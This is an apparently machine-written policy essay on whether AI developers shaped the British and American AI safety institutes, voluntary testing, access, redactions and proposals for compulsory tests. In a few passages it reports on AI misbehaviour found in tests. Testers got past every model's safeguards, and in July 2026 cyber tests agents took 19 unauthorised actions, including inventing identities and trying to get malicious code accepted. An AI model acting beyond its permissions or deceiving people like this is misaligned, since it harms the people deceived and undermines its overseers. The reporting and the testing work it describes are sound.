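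One explanation for why the American institute tests models is that the government put it inside NIST, a measurement agency. NIST had no power to bring lawsuits, break up companies or compensate anybody, but it had decades of experience in measuring things, including face recognition software. Choosing NIST therefore settled much of the method. A critic could fairly ask why the work didn't go to a consumer protection agency, but that question concerns the White House and the Commerce Department more than the developers.

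Developers had a formal role from February 2024, when NIST launched a consortium to help the institute write guidance on evaluations, attacks on safeguards and related subjects. It began with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with many other companies, universities and civil society groups. An industry-heavy consortium can do a lot to shape technical guidance, since companies can spare more staff for working groups than a small charity can. But the institute had announced its focus on evaluation months earlier, so that focus can't have come from the consortium. The institute signed its first agreements to test models before release, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024.

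The institute's tie to industry became more explicit in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI and made it industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems and for joint research on them. This is better evidence for the critics than anything from 2023, because a body with that job has an official reason to keep companies content. But it is evidence about the centre's purpose, and the testing had already begun under an administration that talked mainly about safety before continuing under one more focused on American dominance.

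The claim that developers accepted testing when governments asked is therefore the best supported of the four, at least for Britain. In the United States, the public record is mostly announcements of what the companies agreed to, which rarely include who suggested it.

### Did developers lobby for it?

Anthropic chose this approach. In April 2023, more than six months before the American institute existed, it published a proposal for Congress to give NIST more money to measure AI systems. That was early enough to count as lobbying. It is harder to say whether the proposal changed anything, because NIST was already measuring AI and Anthropic was asking for more of the same work.

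The closest thing to a developer's plan for the British institute is Clark's (2023) blog post of 5 July 2023, *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* Clark argued that the taskforce should focus on evaluating the most advanced models. Its top priority should be the ability to send prompts to any such model, followed by tests for misuse and for misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend). He considered the study of effects on society "incredibly important" but ranked it lower, doubting that the taskforce had any advantage over the universities, think tanks and companies already doing it. He also proposed a staff of 15 to 20 people, most of them engineers and researchers.

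Clark very clearly stated the priorities that critics object to. But he published the statement six weeks after the Downing Street meeting and three weeks after Sunak announced the promise of access, so it can't have caused either. He wrote it while on paternity leave and said it might not match Anthropic's views.

In much of the post, he also warns about companies like his own. He expected them to carry out "mass regulatory capture" unless governments developed technical skills quickly, and he told the taskforce to expect lobbying aimed at capturing it. He thought officials with no technical ability would end up believing whatever industry told them. One purpose of testing would be to check whether OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were telling the truth about their models. He also imagined a government that allowed a company to release a model only if government experts could test it first,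 which is more than Britain obtained. A company with a reputation for caution may gain when governments take its worries seriously, but one that wanted a docile government would be unwise to help educate it.

Shevlane and colleagues, most of whom worked for developers, also called for more than governments adopted. They recommended that policymakers require outside audits of highly capable models, and that regulation make clear that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed.

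Once the institutes existed, developers supported them openly. In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were among dozens of companies, universities and non-profits that asked Congress to put the American institute into law. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. It suggested that a remodelled version of the institute might run the scheme and give companies a single "front door" to the government. CAISI's role as a point of contact, announced less than three months later, resembles this proposal. OpenAI's request came before the decision, but the resemblance could still be a coincidence, since many companies wanted to deal with one agency instead of several.

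There is good evidence that one developer asked for government measurement before the institutes existed, and that several wanted to keep the institutes afterwards. The evidence that any of this made governments choose testing is much weaker.

### What two studies of capture found

Critics sometimes fill that gap by citing general research on regulatory capture.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts in government, research and civil society. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

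Agenda-setting (influence over which problems policymakers discuss and how they think about them) came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control over information in nine. Some comments resemble the critique of the institutes. Interviewees complained that companies define the measures of safety and fairness and like to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else. Some also worried that the companies' safety policies and promises to the White House would set the agenda for regulation.

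However, most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Those who worried about capture mostly feared weak regulation or none at all. To counter industry influence, the study recommends building technical capacity inside government, and mentions full funding for NIST, which houses one of the institutes, as one way to do it. This recommendation is relevant when the study is cited against the institutes.

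The other study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), is much more alarmed in tone. It sorts the ways companies can capture policy into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing". (One of the researchers, William Agnew, also worked on the Ada Lovelace Institute's interview study of evaluation.) The team built the list from earlier research and ten months of weekly expert meetings, then refined it by applying it to 100 news articles, in which they counted 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common justification for industry's position, present in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

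The counts depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They drew 25 from their own collection and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Settling the differences by discussion was a reasonable way to handle a difficult task, but another team might have arrived at quite different totals.

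Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture there is or what causes it. One of their mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing", fairly describes what critics think happened when Britain took up testing. Applying it would require showing that the framing came from industry and that officials adopted it for that reason. Birhane and colleagues don't attempt this for any institute, and neither do Wei and colleagues, whose interviewees were discussing American policy when the US institute was only a few months old. The two studies make it more plausible that developers influenced the institutes' choice of method, but neither shows that they did.

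### Staff from developers

The claim that developers supplied the people is true, though "supplied" is slightly inaccurate, since TIME reported that UK AISI had "poached" well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Three of the most senior technical people at the UK and US institutes had worked for developers. Jade Leung, who was at OpenAI when she co-wrote the paper on extreme risks, became UK AISI's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at both companies. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who also co-wrote the paper, became the US institute's head of AI safety in April 2024.

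People tend to bring their methods to a new job. Someone who has spent years testing models will probably see a new problem as one that a test could solve, while a team of labour lawyers or hospital inspectors would surely have built something different. This kind of influence is more plausible than secret instructions from a former employer, and it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith.

But Britain had decided to test models before Leung could have had much influence on the decision from inside government. The paper that lists OpenAI as her employer appeared in the same month as the Downing Street meeting. Staff from developers strongly influenced how the institutes test, and probably which risks they test for, but most of them arrived after the decision to test at all.

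Hogarth is a different case because he was in charge from June 2023 and had a financial interest. He had invested in many AI companies, including Anthropic, and he sold his Anthropic stake. Tech Monitor reported when he was appointed that he would divest his AI interests. That October, Sarah Munby (2023), the senior official in the technology department, told a House of Lords committee that she and Hogarth had gone through his direct and indirect holdings in detail, and that the department was putting safeguards in place for each one. Selling the Anthropic stake removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but not his friendships in the industry or his habits of thought. These didn't all incline him towards developers in the way critics assume. Two months before his appointment, he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that urged governments to slow the companies down.

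### Were developers the ones pushing?

Hogarth's essay suggests another explanation for the institutes. On this view, the people who promoted testing were a network of researchers and donors who feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some of them happened to work for developers.

Some reporting supports this. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Many people in its circle worried most about catastrophic risks. That December, senior Republicans and Democrats on the House science committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research through the new institute. They complained of a lack of transparency and warned that AI safety work often circulated among the same people without enough outside criticism.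 Politico reported that NIST was planning to work with RAND, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The lawmakers were worried that a research community would gain undue influence over the institute, which is different from the complaint about developers.

The institutes' choice of subjects fits this explanation well. People who fear catastrophe would naturally start with biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control. A company that cared only about profit would have less reason to want a government department to investigate whether its product could help someone make a weapon.

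Developers and people worried about catastrophic risks overlap too much to separate neatly. Clark worked for a developer and wrote with Whittlestone, who studied catastrophic risks at a university. Christiano moved from OpenAI to a non-profit and then into government. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so tracing funding doesn't help much either. Anthropic's founders say they started the company partly because they feared what AI might do. When one of them recommends testing, the company's interests and the founder's own fears may both lead to that recommendation, and counting the employers of a paper's authors can't show which motive was behind it.

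Shevlane and colleagues wanted compulsory audits, and Clark imagined a government that could make its own tests a condition of release. The British and American governments adopted the tests but made them voluntary. This suited developers, but it also suited Sunak's government, which favoured light regulation and wanted to move quickly. Labour, which won the 2024 election, had promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but in May 2026 Birhane and colleagues still listed the British AI bill among the laws that had been delayed.

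## What do developers control when testing is voluntary?

A developer can influence a voluntary test even if it had no part in the decision to test models. Its influence depends on who decides which model the testers get and when, how closely they may examine it, what they may publish, and what happens if the result is bad.

### Which model, and when

On paper, developers decide what access to give to their models. In May 2024, six months after the Bletchley Park summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited press reports that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the early access it wanted to their latest models, and took this as a sign that the voluntary agreements were starting to break down. The companies might have replied that nobody had settled the details, but either way ministers had no means to enforce the promise. The first test results that UK AISI published, also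 in May 2024, were for models already available to the public, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*.

Access later improved. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving the institute recent core models before release, as reported in eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). According to the UK government, nine companies had agreed in 2023 to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. Narayan named only three, though he may not have meant to give a full list.

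Two months later the arrangement broke down again, this time because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without giving it to the British testers. On 22 September it launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get to test those either. The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) put the interruption at 17 days.

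The American government had intervened in a similar way that June. An executive order set up a "voluntary" arrangement for the US government to preview models above a classified threshold before any other partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, and allied countries had no access until the controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) was describing a shift of power from the companies to the government.

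The critique usually describes a company that grants access and an institute that has to ask for it. In 2026 the White House could overrule both. Developers could in theory have refused the September request, but a company that had just been through the June export controls would probably have hesitated. This makes it harder to say that developers control which models UK AISI sees, but it doesn't make the institute any more independent, since for 17 days it depended on the White House instead.

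### How closely testers may look

Access can range from typing questions into a model to reading the company's internal records. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected in 2024 that testers who can't see the training data will struggle to tell whether a model has dangerous abilities that nobody thought to look for.

UK AISI now sometimes gets more access than an ordinary customer. eWEEK reported that when the institute ran 122 cyber tests between 25 and 28 July 2026, the developers' filters against hacking requests were off so that testers could measure the models' full capabilities. This avoids one weakness of testing the public version, where a model may seem harmless only because a filter blocked the request.

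Private evaluators can get deeper access to a developer. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive access like an employee's. The company also set out what it looks for in an evaluator, including expertise and independence, and it does not count anyone who holds shares in the company under evaluation as independent. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and chose METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture to meet them, whereas no company chose UK AISI.

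Developers have a good reason to limit access, because each outsider who can reach a model's inner workings adds a way for someone to steal it. RUSI (2026) compared levels of access with their security risks, and proposed common tiers of access and controls to make the deeper tiers safer. Google's support for the study doesn't make the risks less real, but it does mean that a developer helped pay to develop the terms governments may one day use to ask developers for access.

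### What the public gets to read

METR states the terms of publication at the top of its reviews of Anthropic, so the reviews show how such terms can work. METR is a private evaluator, and a government institute's terms may differ.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it did neither. The reviewers made small changes after the company commented and kept all their conclusions.

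METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later. Its team had much deeper access and examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to give its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

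Deeper access thus left the public with less of the evidence. This probably tends to happen because someone who has seen a company's data knows more secrets than someone who has read only one internal report. But it means readers have to trust METR on a good deal. METR has at least shown that it will disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

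Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, raised the redactions with Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 30 November. According to the transcript Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

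UK AISI has published many findings unfavourable to developers. In December 2025 it announced that it had tested more than 30 models and that testers could get past the safeguards of every one, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's staff had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

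The cyber tests of July 2026 were worse for the companies. In 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent looked up the maintainers of a real open-source program, invented online identities, and tried to persuade a maintainer to accept malicious code. It failed, and UK AISI found no harm from any of the incidents. The disclosure was also unflattering to the institute, which had given the agents internet access.

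OpenAI and Anthropic have also complained that UK AISI's methods differ from those of its American counterpart, according to Raconteur, which suggests that the companies don't control the content of the tests. None of this evidence can show how many findings the institute has kept private, since outsiders wouldn't know about them.

### What happens after a bad result

When testers find a flaw, the developer usually tries to fix it. A member of UK AISI's testing team told The Star that companies work on the flaws it reports and then report back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of the institute's parent department, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. UKTN (2025) quoted Narayan as saying that the purpose was to find flaws with developers and fix them before many people use the system. MLex's summary of the December 2025 results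 offers some evidence of progress, since testers took 40 times longer to break through safeguards than they had two years earlier.

Fixes like these help both the public and the company, which gets skilled testers at no charge. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, calls this a useful free service, and likens UK AISI, which can't make anyone act on a warning, to a very good fire alarm in a building without sprinklers.

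Developers' control over release matters most when the danger comes from what a model can do, because then there may be no flaw to repair. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and chose which businesses would get it early so they could prepare their defences. UK AISI reviewed the model, but as Ritchie points out, the British government had no formal say in the plan. Anthropic's choice was cautious, but ministers would have no more say if another company made a reckless one.

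### Who decides how much risk is too much

A test result can only be judged bad against some standard. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over setting that standard, a job that belongs to democratic institutions. Their subject is military AI, and they mention UK AISI only in passing, but much of their argument also applies to civilian testing.

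The critique starts from a distinction made by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr held that experts should estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, while society, through its representatives and regulators, should decide how much of that risk to accept. He saw experts making that decision too as a sign of an autocratic society.

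His figures for nuclear power show how much remains to be decided once the experts have finished. As an upper limit he recommended the level of risk that people accept in routine living, about one death a year for every 10,000 people. As a design target he proposed one in 100 million, about a hundredth of the minimum risk that everyone runs from natural hazards. In a country of 70 million, the upper limit would allow 7,000 deaths a year and the target fewer than one. (Khlaaf and Myers West's footnote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, but one in 100 million is 0.01 per million.)

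Engineers can turn a limit like this into requirements for equipment. In the grading system that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a protective system of the lowest grade may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times when needed, and one of the highest grade between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. A safety case, in the traditional sense, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies use the term without setting such a limit. A promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" contains no number, and the companies don't define catastrophe.

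The nuclear comparison has weaknesses. Starr was himself an engineer, so an expert made at least the first attempt at society's half of the work. Failure rates also suit equipment better than attackers, because attackers adapt. Someone who wants weapons advice from a chatbot will keep rewording the question. Starr's method should therefore work better for accidents, such as a medical assistant giving dangerous answers, than for deliberate misuse.

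Starr's division of labour is harder to dismiss. Anthropic wrote the early warning threshold that METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed, and METR's disagreement didn't oblige anyone to act. In Starr's terms, UK AISI does the experts' half of the work, which is necessary, but nobody accountable to voters does the other half. Khlaaf and Myers West would also want the tests tied to specific uses, but on the question of control, their argument supports adding a regulator more than stopping the tests.

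AI Now has also questioned the institute's closeness to companies. When UK AISI changed its name in February 2025 and announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Heidy Khlaaf warned in a statement against superficial checks that would clear AI systems for defence use before they were ready. She wrote that such systems need independent evaluation that "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

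The AI Security Institute has instead moved towards closer cooperation with developers, and its homepage advertises a new memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. Such a memorandum usually records what both sides intend and gives neither a right to sue. An institute could still test models without joint research projects. But if it ended all cooperation with developers to protect its independence, it would lose access to unreleased models unless a law required developers to provide it.

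### The medicines model

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted such a law in 2024, modelled on medicines regulation. Drug companies must meet standards that regulators set and supply evidence such as clinical trial results. They often help to shape the standards, for instance by working with regulators on what a trial should measure, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. The institute compared voluntary AI testing to a system in which a drug company sets all the standards and regulators can't refuse approval. The comparison is accurate about approval but unfair to UK AISI about standards, because UK AISI designs tests of its own.

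It proposed powers to compel access to models, training data and documentation, and to block releases or remove unsafe products from the market. It estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and that AI might cost more because of the computing and skills needed. Levies on industry could help to pay, as they do in medicines and finance. Money now looks like less of an obstacle. The government's latest Budget put £500 million into a package that includes testing advanced AI, though it also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

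On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a report that was more favourable to UK AISI than its earlier work. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the report credited UK AISI with world-class technical capacity but found that it still relied on companies' cooperation and had too little connection to regulators who could act on its findings. It proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and step in when harm appeared. The report criticises the arrangements around the testing and assumes that the testing itself is worth having.

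Two parliamentary committees have moved in the same direction. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* discussed testing by regulators before sale among the problems with existing protections. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers over model access, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop.

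### Objections to compulsory tests

Tests that can't prove a model safe are a poor basis for a licence. Raconteur adds that institutes in different countries use different tests, so a model might do well in one country and badly in another. This is a strong objection to fixed pass marks but a weak one to compulsory access, since a law could require developers to hand over their models without treating any score as proof of safety. Legislators would still have to decide what counts as the model. As eWEEK notes, a rule could cover the bare model or an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection, and the July incidents involved agents.

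Compulsion might also make companies trust UK AISI less, and they could stop sharing their worries if a regulator might use them as evidence. Ritchie, who favours a regulator, takes this concern seriously and would keep the two bodies separate, with strict limits on what they share. He notes that companies already trust UK AISI not to pass confidential information to the competition and communications regulators. He is just as worried that, even without compulsion, companies will cooperate less as models become more dangerous, partly because a company that has heard about a risk may find it harder to defend itself in court.

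The objection that most influences ministers is that Britain's market is too small for the country to make demands of developers. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests and warned that acting alone could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute had thought that Britain, with a market of nearly 70 million people, could require developers to give access as a condition of doing business, though it also wanted Britain to align with the US and the EU.

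Keeping testing voluntary hasn't guaranteed access either. Britain had no testing law when it lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes researchers giving MPs that warning in July, a day before a Commons committee wrote that the country might not be able to rely even on its allies.

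However, while a British law could stop a company from selling an untested model in Britain, it couldn't make an American company defy Washington. If such a law had existed in September, the likely result would have been no British test and no British release. Ritchie answers that a regulator needn't block models automatically and that having the power to do so would give Britain more leverage in negotiations. That may be right, but it depends on how the White House would respond.

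### Where the law stands

British ministers have kept open the option of intervening but have not used it. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September 2026 that the full range of interventions remained under consideration. Three weeks later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham wants an international agreement that lets independent experts check that developers are managing risks, and he told MPs that those experts might work inside the companies. For now he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluation, and Reynolds has since ruled out the testing law.

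The EU already has compulsory powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and document the results. The AI Office can demand access to a model and evaluate it, and the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The Act's timetable allowed fines for these developers from August 2026. But developers do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, unlike drug companies, which need a regulator's approval before selling a medicine.

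In the United States, federal testing remains formally voluntary. A presidential task force announced on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic says that companies signing a White House accord pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. States have gone further on disclosure. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Publishing, reporting and auditing are different from giving a government tester access to a model before release.

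### When a developer asks for binding tests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for more than most of these laws contain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

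Critics of the institutes have used the same phrase about voluntary tests. If a developer's approval is enough to condemn both voluntary and compulsory testing, it can't help anyone choose between them. What the developer would give up is a better guide. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would lose much of its freedom to decide whether outsiders test its models and what follows from a bad result. That counts against the idea that developers as a group want to keep control of testing.

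Anthropic could still benefit from a law requiring outside testing. A company with a large safety staff can meet strict rules more cheaply than a new rival can, and if the rules bind everyone, it no longer loses customers by being cautious. A critic can accept this and still want the law, since it may serve both the public and Anthropic. The law's details, especially its rules on publication, would matter more than who supports it. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence in the same month that its chief executive asked for compulsory outside testing. If the law let developers keep the right to remove evidence, they would still control much of what the public learns.

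## Was testing the fastest way to build state capacity?

Someone can accept that developers control much of the testing and still think Britain was right to start with it. Defenders argue that testing built state capacity, meaning a government's own staff, skills, tools and access for understanding a problem and acting on it. They say that in 2023 governments knew too little about advanced AI to regulate it well. Testing needed no new law and gave specialists a reason to join the government, and what they learned would be useful to any later regulator.

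Much of this case comes from Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce and then the institute. In the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report, from May 2024, he began his account of the first year with the words "First, we built state capacity".

### How quickly the British institute grew

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the technology department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, who had paused his PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report, Hogarth counted more than 50 years of such experience across his new team. Adding up years can make a small team look stronger than it is, since five people with ten years each have the same total as 25 people with two. Still, going from three years of experience to 50 in one summer is fast for a government department.

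Hogarth reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the team had tripled by late October. The following February, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute* that the team had 23 technical researchers and that he wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. TIME, Beaumont (2025) in *Our 2025 year in review*, and The Star give figures for later dates.

| Date | People | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 frontier AI researcher | None |
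| September 2023 | Over 50 years' combined experience | Partners chosen, tests in preparation |
| October 2023 | 150 years' combined experience | Demonstrations in preparation for the Bletchley summit |
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers | First tests of unreleased models under way |
| May 2024 | Over 30 technical researchers | First published results, on public models |
| January 2025 | No new figure | 16 models tested, at least 3 of them before release |
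| December 2025 | No new figure | More than 30 models tested |
| May 2026 | About 100 employees | Claude Mythos Preview assessed the month before |

The government committed £100 million at the start, and by May 2026 The Star put the total backing at £360 million.

Testing of unreleased models began about eight months after Hogarth's arrival, and the first results were published after eleven. The EU AI Act took much longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it came into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

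Britain has been slower still to legislate. Labour promised binding rules before it won the July 2024 election, but in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The nearest thing is a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems, which ministers proposed in October 2026 for a cyber security bill (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

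### What the government needed to know

The UK government argued in the institute's founding document that governments needed to understand AI better than they did in order to write effective rules for it. It added that only governments can run some tests, because those tests need very sensitive national security knowledge. Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as saying that nobody in government could get AI regulation right, and replied that this couldn't be true if society was to get through the next few years successfully.

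Hogarth's count of one researcher covers only his own department. The intelligence agencies also had AI specialists, including Adam Beaumont of GCHQ, who later ran the institute. But these specialists were unlikely to help a minister draft a law on chatbots.

A more serious objection is that the knowledge a government needs depends on what it wants to do. A minister who wants to ban models that can help make a pathogen needs someone who can identify them. Deciding who should pay when a chatbot gives ruinous tax advice takes much less technical knowledge. Courts have long decided who pays for a faulty lift without requiring judges to know how to build one. A lack of technical knowledge was therefore a good reason to delay rules such as the ban, but a rather poor reason to delay rules on liability.

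### Speed compared with what?

Opening an institute is easily faster than passing a law like the AI Act, which created duties for companies across 27 countries, because opening an institute creates no duties for anyone.

The government could instead have hired the same people into existing regulators. Britain's medicines regulator already had legal powers over software that diagnoses patients, so twenty AI researchers could have started work there in 2023 without waiting for new legislation. They would have had fewer models to examine but more power to act on what they found.

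Dividing the specialists among regulators would also have had problems. No British regulator had clear authority over a general-purpose model before its release. Splitting twenty specialists among ten regulators would have given each regulator two, who would probably have spent much of their time explaining AI to their colleagues. One team in one building can build a shared set of tests, which is hard for pairs working at separate regulators.

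Britain never tried building capacity through a regulator instead, so nobody can say how fast that would have been. The best available evidence is about why specialists joined the institute, because the alternative would have depended on whether they would join a regulator too.

### Why specialists joined

In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Pay for these researchers had risen sharply, and AI companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. Hogarth tried to match the companies on everything except money. He wanted researchers to have the same resources for safety work as they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, including computing power and deep access to the companies' models.

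Hiring went better than some people expected. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth that he might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving joined about seven months later. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars, according to The Star. The institute also needed unusual help with hiring. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it took the problem in 2024 to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment and published the report.

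Access to unreleased models probably helped the institutes attract researchers, which supports the defence that testing was the fastest way to build state capacity. Researchers who like studying the newest models would have had less reason to join a regulator that couldn't get them.

However, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, did not mention testing when he explained its success to CEPA, a think tank. He credited early political will, freedom to operate, funding, and top talent. The American institute opened at about the same time and did similar work, but it had far less money and much less reliable political support, and it stayed small. This suggests that Sunak's backing and budget account for much of Britain's speed. A regulator given £100 million and the same freedom could plausibly have hired many of the same people. Some regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority,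 set their own pay.

The state can also lose capacity when the people it hired leave. Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped plan the early research, returned to academia and advocacy after six months, and Bradley is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ministers objecting that Matt Clifford, the former adviser on the taskforce, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford didn't run tests, but his move shows that the companies can also hire people who learned how government handles AI.

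The institute's testing software, Inspect, is harder to lose. The institute released it for free in May 2024, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

### The Mythos assessment

The best evidence that Britain had gained a capacity it couldn't have improvised is its testing of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but held back from general release. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

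In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model had completed one before April 2025. The institute then tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

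The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, because the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed a simulation of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial targets. Testers stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words), and the model was still improving as it approached that limit.

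Readers missed some of this care. CEPA wrote that the institute had warned Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure", a considerably stronger claim than the institute's findings supported.

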